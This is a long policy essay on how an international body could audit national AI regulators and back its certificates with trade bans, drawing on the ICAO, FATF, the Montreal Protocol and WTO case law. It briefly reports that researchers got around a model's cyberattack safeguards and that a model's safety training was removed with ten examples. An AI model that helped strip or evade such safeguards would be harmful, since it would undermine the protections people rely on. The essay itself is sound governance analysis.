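Foreign governments cannot easily tell whether a country audits its own developers well. The country's regulator may have excellent rules but too few staff to enforce them, or may overlook violations by a company the government is proud of. The Beijing statement called for an international audit to settle such doubts, but did not specify who would carry it out or what a country would have to show.

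The most complete answer is the International AI Organization (IAIO), which Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), several months before the statement. Most of the twelve authors worked at universities and research centres, and two were from Microsoft.

The IAIO would write minimum standards together with national regulators and companies, and then certify countries. To be certified, a country would need to have put the standards into law and have a regulator capable of enforcing them. The IAIO could not punish anyone, but its certificate would matter because member countries would refer to it in their trade laws. The design excludes AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

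Some industries certify firms rather than countries. The Forest Stewardship Council has private bodies inspect timber companies and trace wood through the supply chain. Certifying AI firms this way would put foreign inspectors inside the leading laboratories, and a private certifier could not order a dangerous project to stop. But certifying a country gives little assurance about any particular model, because the country could have a reckless developer that its regulator has not caught yet.

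### What a certified country would have to do

Trager and colleagues sketch a national system with three kinds of licence:

| Licence | Who would need it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anyone training a model above, for example, 10^24 FLOP | Details of the data, training method and hardware in advance; an evaluation of the risks; controls on copying, export and harmful fine-tuning after release |
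| Firm | Companies that train models with more than a set amount of compute | Good security, care in sharing models, a record of obeying the rules |
| Data centre | Sites and operators above, for example, 1,000 data-centre chips | A record of every chip bought, protection against theft, no service to unlicensed firms or projects, reports of customers' frontier training |

The two numbers are reasonably consistent, since a site with 1,000 chips needs about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP. The data-centre licence is probably the most useful of the three for an auditor because it produces evidence that does not come from the developers. For example, the regulator can spot a problem if an operator reports a large training run that has no model licence.

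No major AI power would clearly pass on these terms today, since none requires permission to train a large model. Governments could choose their own legal methods under the design, so the EU might argue that requiring notice of training runs and having the power to take models off the market are as good as a licence. Many of the IAIO's early disputes would probably be about whether such alternatives are equivalent.

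Small countries may not be able to afford a regulator with the necessary skills. The IAIO could monitor firms for governments that request it, while those governments remained responsible for penalties. This would be cheaper than building fifty small agencies and could get a country certified sooner. However, the IAIO would be judging its own work when it audited these countries, so people from outside the organisation should do those audits.

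### How aviation, shipping and finance do it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards and audits how each state supervises its airlines, airports and aircraft. Its auditors look at the state's aviation laws and practical matters such as licensing and the handling of safety problems. ICAO publishes each state's level of compliance. It can identify a "significant safety concern" if a state may be unable to oversee its industry properly.

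ICAO leaves the penalties to national authorities. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards. It assesses the country's oversight rather than individual airlines, so a bad rating affects every airline from that country. The FAA can keep a failing country's airlines out of the United States, although in practice those that already fly there can usually continue their existing services but not add new ones.

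States that fail an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained local officials until the country had resolved its safety concern.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, audits states against its shipping rules but cannot enforce them. Other countries may detain ships from a state that falls short or turn them away from their ports. Ships from compliant states can also face inspections and delays after using the noncompliant state's ports, which gives its trading partners a reason to complain.

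The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, is the best model for AI because it assesses whether a country's measures work as well as whether they exist. Its assessors check each country against 40 recommendations on what it should have in place and 11 "immediate outcomes", such as whether the authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering. FATF puts countries with weak measures on a public "grey" or "black" list.

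An AI audit would need to test both a country's laws and their outcomes. Auditors would check whether the law requires developers to report large training runs. They might also check how many of last year's runs the regulator knew about before they began, and what it did about the others.

### Whether the audits work

Trager and colleagues support their approach by noting that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but these figures provide very little evidence about the effect of audits. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved enormously over those 75 years, and ICAO did not begin its universal audits of states until 1999. A fair test would compare countries that corrected an audit finding with similar countries that did not.

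The figures for finance are more relevant. The share of countries complying with FATF's 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% by 2022. Audits can plausibly cause that kind of change, but it would also be expected if governments only wanted to pass them. In the report with the 76% figure, FATF warned that many countries still had substantial trouble taking effective action. It is unclear whether money laundering has fallen, since criminals hide it and nobody can measure it well. AI auditors would have an easier job in this respect, because chips and large data centres are easier to count than dirty money.

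A bad rating can be expensive. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that being put on the grey list reduces capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They studied emerging and developing economies, so the effect on a rich country with a leading AI industry might be quite different.

Powerful countries may also be less likely to get a bad rating. The United States got the lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies in FATF's 2016 evaluation, but it has never been on the grey list. Listing depends on a country's ratings as a whole, so a country can have a serious gap and keep its good standing even without favouritism. An AI standard should therefore include a few requirements that good marks elsewhere cannot offset, such as knowing about every training run above the threshold.

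Politics can also influence such a body more openly. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the invasion of Ukraine, not because Russia had failed an evaluation. Members of an AI body would face similar pressure to use it against an adversary.

### One certification from start to finish

The steps in this example follow the practice of the aviation and finance bodies, but the country, numbers and deadlines are invented. The country has two frontier developers, nine large data centres and a regulator with 40 staff.

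| Month | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Application | The government sends its AI law, the regulator's budget and staff numbers, and a list of licensed models, firms and data centres |
| 1–3 | Document review | Auditors compare the law with the standard and find that the regulator cannot enter a data centre without the owner's consent |
| 5 | Site visit | Six auditors spend two weeks with the regulator. They read its files on 6 of the 12 models it licensed last year, interview staff and watch an inspection |
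| 7 | Draft finding | The auditors report the gap in the law and a failure of enforcement |
| 8 | Final finding | The government comments on the draft, and a panel without members from that country decides |
| 8–14 | Time to correct | Parliament grants the power of entry, and the regulator works on the enforcement problem |
| 15 | Certification | After a short second visit, the IAIO certifies the country for three years |
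| 31 | Early review | A new government has cut the regulator's staff to 15, and auditors return |
| 32–34 | Warning | The government has 90 days to restore the regulator's capacity |
| 35 | Loss | The IAIO withdraws the certificate, and other members' trade restrictions take effect |

The enforcement failure came from two sets of records. Customs officials had counted 46,000 imported AI chips, but the licensed data centres held only 40,000. If each of the other 6,000 sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, together they could reach the model threshold in

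10^24 / (6,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 417,000 seconds, or about five days

There may be an innocent explanation for the missing chips. Universities may have bought some, and traders may have re-exported others. The regulator fails the audit because it cannot say where the chips are, and it can pass later by tracing them.

The auditors judge the regulator's work by reading its files, and never need to see a model's parameters or code. The files may still contain sensitive details, so the regulator might black out training methods but leave in the dates, test results and decisions.

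Without a warning stage, the IAIO could only certify a country or expel it from the market, and it would be very reluctant to fail a large economy. A public warning similar to FATF's grey list would let it respond to a moderate failure and give foreign customers time to prepare.

### Keeping secrets from the auditors

An international body could spread the technology it was meant to control. Its staff could learn training methods and pass them on, or a hostile state could hack its files. This fear is reasonable because less advanced states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to obtain nuclear secrets.

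The main reply from Trager and colleagues is that companies would answer to regulators at home. An American agency would examine American developers, and the IAIO would examine the agency. This addresses the problem of secrecy well, but it weakens the audit because the IAIO would depend on information from the regulator it was testing. A government that wanted to protect a national champion could give auditors false files. The IAIO would need to check the regulator's claims against chip sales, satellite images and reports from whistleblowers. The design includes an optional register of AI chips and their owners, which seems useful enough to make mandatory.

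Home supervision also does not protect the secrets used to write a standard. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. The compute threshold should then fall, but explaining why would reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that the company's own regulator could handle such a discovery until it begins to spread. Officials could also estimate efficiency from models' compute and test scores, without knowing the training methods.

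For harder cases, the IAIO paper draws on how the IAEA handles intelligence. After missing Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the agency began to consider material from national intelligence services. It let only a few staff see this material, made them sign confidentiality agreements, punished breaches and tightened its security. Governments could also brief the director general in private. Research by Allison Carnegie, who co-wrote the IAIO paper, and Austin Carson found that these measures led governments to share more.

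The comparison is imperfect because a government that gives the IAEA intelligence is usually exposing somebody else's secrets for its own benefit, whereas the IAIO would want information about that government's own leading companies. The authors accept that frontier states would sometimes refuse to share it. A state could recommend a standard without explaining why, but other members would have less reason to adopt it.

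Recent events suggest that refusals would be common. Until October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). A government that hesitated to share models with a close ally would be very unlikely to show them to a body with Chinese and Russian members. Confidential technical checks might eventually help, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) presents them as a way to reduce tension between states.

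### Who sits on the board

Rival powers would fight over the IAIO's board because it could decide what their companies may sell abroad. Trager and colleagues think this dispute would be harder to settle than in aviation or nuclear energy, where the great powers had more interests in common. They are unsure whether the IAIO should belong to the UN. It could instead be an independent non-profit like ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, or a partnership of governments, companies and civil society.

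One proposal is to borrow a rule from the IAEA, whose board reserves ten seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar rule for AI would guarantee the leading states a say, and the reserved seats would be reassigned as other states caught up. Countries without frontier developers would also have seats. Other ways to give powerful states more influence include weighted voting and decisions by consensus.

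Reserved seats are probably necessary, since the United States and China would not accept a body they could not influence. Requiring consensus for certification would be a mistake, though, because any country could veto a finding that it had failed. The board should adopt the standards, and an independent panel should decide whether each country meets them, as in the worked example. Under one proposal, the board could elect the staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. That might make the IAIO more widely accepted, but auditors who need votes to keep their jobs would have a reason not to offend large countries.

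A smaller club of friendly countries would avoid some of these disputes and could share information more freely, but countries outside it would have less reason to see its decisions as fair. The club could enforce stricter rules alongside a global minimum. A frontier state that distrusted the IAIO's findings could run its own assessments, as the FAA does in aviation.

### Audits that go out of date

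AI changes much faster than aircraft do. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a country that the IAIO certified with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have to lower it to about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the end of a three-year certificate to cover equally capable models.

Trager and colleagues reply that the standards body could revise its rules often and that national regulators could act quickly between audits. This is more convincing for countries than for companies, because a regulator with good staff and strong powers will probably still have them next year. But the rules go out of date, so certified countries should have to adopt each revision by a deadline, perhaps 60 days. Meeting that deadline would be difficult for a country that sets its threshold in a statute.

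Yearly reports on staff, licences and chips would help the IAIO notice problems between visits. ICAO similarly now monitors states continuously instead of relying only on periodic audits.

Setting up the organisation could take longer than any audit cycle. The proposal called for a global summit to start the process and agreement on the structure within six months. It cited the convention behind ICAO, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. More than three years after the proposal, no government has founded an IAIO.

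### Whether an existing body could do it

China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, with 29 founding members. The intergovernmental body has a headquarters and says it wants AI to be safe (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Its members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). Neither article mentions audits of members, and governments that see the organization as a Chinese project would be slow to trust any audit findings it issued.

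The UN has a wider membership but nothing like an inspectorate. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for two days a year, does not negotiate, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget, according to Camelli and de Mooij in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). They recommend that it work towards a common framework for testing frontier models and templates for countries to recognise one another's rules, both of which would help an auditor. The UN's new scientific panel could supply evidence for a standard, but that is different from certifying governments.

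In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks and called for international oversight (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). He suggested that they begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). These could form the basis of an audit, but his call did not create a body to conduct one.

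Scientists and companies have proposed other bodies. In October, about 400 scientists called for a body to set containment standards for AI capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. OpenAI wants an international organisation that could help countries slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). This authority could supply technical expertise, but companies should not certify the governments that regulate them.

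Two treaty proposals would check compliance more directly than the IAIO. Scholefield and colleagues propose that a network of national AI safety institutes oversee audits of models, security and company governance. These institutes already employ suitable experts, but they belong to the governments that an international audit would have to assess. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would have a coalition led by the United States and China verify the limits on training. This would require far more intrusive checks than certifying regulators.

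The closest match is a September 2026 call by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. The call, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability levels. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not those of the United States or China. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that month that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

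These governments could begin without waiting for a universal treaty. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could found the IAIO and let others join later. FATF began similarly, as a G7 project. The September signatories could start by auditing one another's regulators, though many, such as Finland and Kenya, have no frontier developer to regulate. Those audits would test the procedure, but not how well it works when a government is protecting one of the world's most valuable companies.

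## Closing markets to AI from uncertified countries

In the 2023 design by Trager and colleagues, three trade measures would give the IAIO's certificates their force:

- An import ban. Companies may import or sell AI products only if every country in the AI supply chain has a certificate.
- An export ban. Companies may not sell AI chips, models or other inputs to uncertified countries.
- An enforcement condition. A country must write both bans into its own law to obtain and keep a certificate.

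Aviation has a milder version of the import ban. China's civil aviation law, for example, recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards.

The export ban would be modeled on existing agreements on missile parts and on materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Members of these agreements share information about sensitive sales and promise not to sell what another member has refused, so a buyer turned down by one member cannot go to another. A country would probably need a certificate to buy advanced chips, but governments could still refuse a certified rival on other grounds. This makes the certificate less attractive to the countries whose cooperation matters most.

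### What the enforcement condition changes

A trade ban costs the country that imposes it money. Suppose a member would lose $1 billion a year by giving up cheap AI from uncertified countries, while its certificate lets it earn $20 billion a year from other members (both figures are invented). Without the enforcement condition, it can skip the ban, saving the $1 billion, and still earn the $20 billion. Every other member has the same incentive to free-ride, a common problem in international agreements, so the bans may never come into force.

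Under the enforcement condition, a member that didn't enforce the ban would lose its certificate and the $20 billion. Enforcement becomes the default, and members that want to avoid it would have to change the rules together.

The arrangement depends on the size of the club, though. Suppose one large market accounts for $12 billion of the member's $20 billion, and that market leaves the club. The member can now sell there without a certificate. It must also stop buying AI from there, which costs it another $10 billion.

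| | Before the large market leaves | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly earnings that depend on the certificate | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| Yearly cost of enforcing the bans | $1 billion | $11 billion |

The member now does better by leaving too, and its departure makes the certificate worth less to everyone who remains. Trager and colleagues expect that such a cascade could end the agreement or reduce it to a weaker version in which members choose whether to enforce it.

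Under the proposal, the enforcement condition is optional, and countries could have some time before it applies. It could sensibly take effect once members of the AI agreement made up most of the world market. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, similarly came into force only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals had ratified it.

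### A camera with a foreign model inside

The import ban is hardest to apply to products that contain somebody else's AI. Suppose a company in a certified country makes a security camera that describes what it sees. The company has downloaded an open-weight model from an uncertified country, fine-tuned it on its own footage and compressed it to fit in the camera. The model has 8 billion parameters and its original developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, so its training compute was

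6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 4 gigabytes, about as much as a long film. The company wants to sell the camera in another certified country, but the import ban, read literally, covers it.

| Who checks | What they can see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customs officers | The camera, its paperwork and the country that made it | A file in the camera's memory, or a model that arrives later as a software update |
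| A cloud host | Who the customer is, how many chips it uses, and any model it chose from the host's own catalogue | A model that the customer uploaded under another name or in encrypted form |
| An app store | Model files packed into the camera's phone app | A model on the company's server that sends only its answers to the app |
| A buyer | The camera's answers and the seller's written assurances | The origin of a model that fine-tuning has changed |

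Officials could ask a company to declare which model it used. Most established companies would answer truthfully if a false declaration carried a large fine, and that may be enough for ordinary commerce. Officials would need evidence from the model itself to catch companies that lie.

The simplest evidence that a product contains a banned model is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Identical files have the same hash, but fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash completely. Fingerprinting is more robust because it looks for distinctive patterns in a model's parameters or answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists fingerprinting and watermarking among the defences against copied models. However, these tests make mistakes. Suppose officials test 10,000 products, of which 200 contain a banned model, and the test detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the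 others. It would flag 180 products that contain the model and 98 that don't, so about a third of the flagged products would be false positives.

Officials who know which model a product contains may still not know which country the model came from. According to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on foreign chips, which they reach through partners outside China. A Chinese company's model could therefore be trained in a data centre in a certified country. The rule should require certificates from both the developer's country and the data centre's, because each government controls only part of the work.

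#### Narrower bans

The design also contains a broader version of the import ban, which covers any AI that a company used while developing a product. Furniture would fall under it if the designer had asked a foreign chatbot for ideas. Nobody could enforce that, since the finished chair contains no trace of the chatbot. A government could choose a narrower rule:

| Rule | The camera | A chatbot that the uncertified country's developer runs itself | A large open-weight model from that country on a local cloud | The furniture |
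|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used anywhere in development | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Products that contain or use a model | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Direct access from the developer only | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP only | Allowed | Banned if above | Banned if above | Allowed |

A rule on direct access is the easiest to enforce because the developer has to take payments, advertise and run a service that officials can block. It also puts financial pressure on developers. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers earn little from text models at home and rely increasingly on foreign demand. The pressure would be weaker on DeepSeek, which they describe as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model.

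But if the rule stopped there, a local cloud company could download the same developer's open-weight model and sell access to it. A threshold would close some of that gap, because large models need many chips and most businesses therefore use them through a few big cloud companies, whose catalogues officials can check. Combining the two narrower rules therefore seems best. The combination would allow the camera, but it would also allow any small model that had learned dangerous abilities from a larger one.

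No version of the market restriction would control private copying of models. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025 and that free software can run compressed models on ordinary computers. He argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards places that nobody monitors. This is a good argument against trying to ban downloads, but a much weaker one against denying a developer its paying customers.

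Gomes also points out that a model's origin reveals little about the finished product. Researchers removed the safety training from one commercial model with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The camera company could do the same to a model from a certified country.

### What trade law allows

A ban on AI from uncertified countries would probably break several basic rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It would then be legal only under an exception, and governments have often lost cases in which they relied on one. An appendix to the 2023 report argues that the bans are, on their face, compatible with WTO rules, which is too optimistic.

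Which trade rules apply depends on what the ban covers. The camera is a good, so the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) applies. Access to a chatbot on a foreign server is most likely a service, which the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers. WTO members have not settled whether a downloaded model is a good or a service.

None of these agreements mentions AI, but they are still unlikely to exempt it. In 2009 the WTO's Appellate Body, then its highest court, ruled that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings included music sent over the internet, although the promise did not mention it.

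#### The basic rules

WTO members must treat similar goods from all other members equally. In 1952 a GATT panel ruled against Belgium, which charged a levy on some foreign goods unless the exporting country had a suitable system of family allowances. A certification scheme resembles the Belgian levy because it treats similar products differently according to the laws of the country they come from.

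Members must also treat imports no worse than similar domestic products, so a country that banned the camera would have to stop its own companies from selling cameras with the same AI model.

Another rule forbids most bans and quotas on imports and exports, so it is also a problem for the chip restrictions. China lost a case in 2014 over its export limits on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need.

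The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set product standards for purposes such as safety and national security. Under the agreement, a standard that follows an international one is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The appendix suggests that the IAIO could write that international standard. But in a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body ruled that an international standard must come from a body open to all WTO members, and that a group countries could join only by invitation did not qualify. An IAIO founded as a club would not qualify either. The agreement also covers only goods, and it deals with their characteristics and how companies make them, so it may not cover the quality of a foreign country's regulator.

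Countries must treat all WTO members equally for almost all services. They must open a market and treat foreign suppliers like domestic ones only where they have promised to, as many have for computer services. In a 2005 case brought by Antigua and Barbuda over online betting, the WTO's Appellate Body decided that an American ban on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero. A ban on foreign chatbots could face the same complaint.

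#### The exception for safety

Both GATT and GATS allow measures that are necessary to protect human life or health. According to the appendix, WTO judges decide whether a measure is necessary by considering how important its aim is, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade, and then asking whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

Preventing a catastrophe would easily count as an important aim, so the argument would be about alternatives. The exporting country would say that officials could test the model instead of banning everything from its territory. The importing country could reply that tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that someone has to supervise the developer during training. That reply is convincing for a frontier model but not for a product like a camera, which gives governments a legal reason to prefer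 a narrow ban.

A necessary measure must still avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries, and the United States lost the most relevant case on this point. It had banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained, and the Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the aim was legitimate but the United States had applied the ban unfairly. In practice it had required other countries to copy the American programme. It had negotiated seriously with some countries but not others, and had refused certificates without a hearing or written reasons. It had also turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when they were caught with turtle-safe nets.

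The United States then agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, allowed individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp and continued to negotiate. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

Under trade law, a government may use country certificates, but a careful company in an uncertified country would probably need its own way into the market. That route would make the IAIO's scheme somewhat less effective, because it would take some pressure off the company's government, which the scheme is meant to influence.

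In other cases, countries lost because they favoured some suppliers over others. The United States lost the betting case partly because an American law on horse racing appeared to let domestic companies take bets online. In a 2007 case, the Appellate Body accepted Brazil's ban on retreaded tyres as a health measure, but Brazil lost because it had exempted its regional trading partners. A country that banned uncertified AI but exempted a close ally would face the same objection.

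#### The exception for security

The appendix also relies on GATT's security exception, under which a government may take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The exception covers only nuclear materials, trade in arms and military supplies, and war or another emergency in international relations.

In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges can check for themselves whether such an emergency exists. Russia won that case, over its restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. In 2022 panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. A permanent peacetime scheme for certifying countries fits the security exception poorly, though a ban on exporting chips that armed forces use might fit better.

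GATT has a separate exception for obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace. A Security Council resolution would therefore make the bans much easier to defend legally, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto it.

A government might also ignore the problem. The WTO's Appellate Body has not been able to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses before a panel can appeal and leave the case unresolved, as the United States did after the steel rulings. But an exporting country that cannot get a final ruling may impose restrictions of its own.

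#### A rule that might survive

A government that wanted to stay within the law could draft its ban along these lines:

1. The ban covers only paid access to models above 10^25 FLOP, including access through a local cloud company.
2. Domestic developers must meet the same standard, with the same exemptions.
3. A country can obtain a certificate with different laws if they work equally well.
4. A developer in an uncertified country can apply on its own if it accepts equally strict outside audits, including visits during training.
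5. Applicants get a hearing, written reasons and an appeal, and every country has the same time to prepare.
6. Any WTO member can join the body that sets the standards.

The individual applications in item 4 could use something like the "governance passports" that United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* proposes as a condition of market access. These passports are records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model, and outsiders can audit them.

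### Whether trade measures make treaties work

Trager and colleagues support their design with a large review of research on treaties. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* identified treaties on trade and finance as the exception.

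The 2023 report takes this to mean that treaties with "a trade component" are much more likely to succeed. That overstates the result, because the successful treaties governed trade and finance themselves. Treaties that promise more trade usually reward the governments and companies that carry them out, while a safety treaty places a burden on them and restricts trade as the penalty for not complying.

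A different result from the same review is more relevant. Poirier and Hoffman conclude in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement mechanisms could make other kinds of treaty more effective. But the review's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defines enforcement broadly, including fines and public criticism as well as legal penalties. Governments may also accept strong enforcement mainly when they already intend to comply, which could make enforcement look more effective than it is.

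Labour rules in trade agreements are closer to the AI proposal, because a country can lose market access for mistreating workers. *Labor clauses in trade agreements* argues that clauses backed by sanctions are more likely to raise standards, particularly in developing countries that export to large, rich markets. The leading AI developers, however, are in the United States and China, which have huge markets of their own. The paper also argues that clauses that set up strong institutions for monitoring and technical help are likely to work well, so some of the benefit may not need sanctions.

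#### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a trade-backed safety treaty. From 1990, its members banned imports of the main ozone-damaging chemicals from non-members, and they later extended the ban to products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could be exempted if the members found that it complied with the treaty's limits. By 2009 every UN country had joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered.

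The bans probably helped. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992 after expanding its own production of the chemicals. But chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and a fund paid developing countries to switch. Because all of this happened at once, we can't tell from the treaty's success how much the trade bans achieved on their own.

The protocol also required members to consider banning products that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained any, such as circuit boards that a factory had cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that such a ban was not feasible. Laboratories can at least test for the chemicals in products that still contain them, such as refrigerators. A ban on anything whose makers used uncertified AI would resemble the measure the members rejected, so it may not be feasible either.

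### How governments close AI markets today

Governments already restrict trade in AI, but not through audits of countries:

| Measure | What it restricts | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models sold or offered in the EU | Whether the developer meets EU rules |
| US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Foreign access to two American models | The Commerce Department's view of the security risk |
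| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Transfers of listed AI technologies abroad | A ministry's list and export licences |
| Audit-based ban (proposed) | AI from uncertified countries | An international audit of the country's regulation |

#### The EU

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based. A developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there, keep technical documents and publish a summary of its training data. It must also notify the Commission of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These requirements depend on the developer and the model, so a company can comply even if its home country has no AI law, and strong regulation at home does not exempt it.

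The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also offer a practical way to regulate AI models inside imported products such as cameras. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its market, a company that builds the model into a product for sale there takes on the developer's duties. Regulators can then enforce those duties against that company and do not need to search cameras at the port.

EU privacy law is closer to an audit of countries. The Commission decides whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately, and companies can send data freely to countries that pass. They can still send data to other countries under approved contracts, which resembles the individual route in the shrimp case. But the EU makes these decisions alone.

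#### The American order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

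The stated reason for the order was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order followed reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards against cyberattacks.

Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented in several ways. The department treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although its published advice from 2009, 2011 and 2014 was that using cloud software is not an export. It also applied rules about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

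On 26 June the department exempted a list of approved organisations from its controls on Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It removed the remaining controls four days later, and Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

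The episode shows that a government can close a market within hours if one company controls all access to a model. The same action would have been far less effective against an open-weight model, because users could have kept running their copies.

The order also lacked almost all the features of a fair audit. It applied "until further notice", according to the letter quoted by News Times (2026), and officials did not publish it. Other government departments did not review it, and the official responsible for export controls told Congress that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026). It was unclear who would decide whether access could return, a question raised in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). When the controls ended, it was also unclear which changes had satisfied the government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos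 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, so another developer could not have learned from the case what it needed to do. Under an audit-based rule, a country would know the standard in advance and learn what it had to correct.

#### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The proposal would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not.

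This is almost the reverse of the American order, which covered remote use. It also allows the kind of trade that an import ban on direct access would block, so a Chinese chatbot could be legal to export from China but barred from a certified country.

The draft would only lightly restrict open models. It would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences to developers who wanted to publish more. The controls would not cover products made with the listed technologies, as the ministry explains in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). China has therefore avoided the supply-chain problem that the 2023 design creates.

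Public comments closed on 15 November, but MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026) already requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, with details of the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

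The ministry gives safety as one reason for the controls, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes them mainly as a way to limit transfers of technology that matters in the competition with Washington. The draft promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Countries would qualify by joining, without an audit of how well they regulate AI.

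## Whether countries would join

An audit-based market would ask much more of a government than China's organisation does: new laws, a capable regulator, visits from foreign auditors and a ban on some imports. A government gains by joining if

earnings it would otherwise lose + safety and technology it obtains > cost of compliance + value of any lost lead

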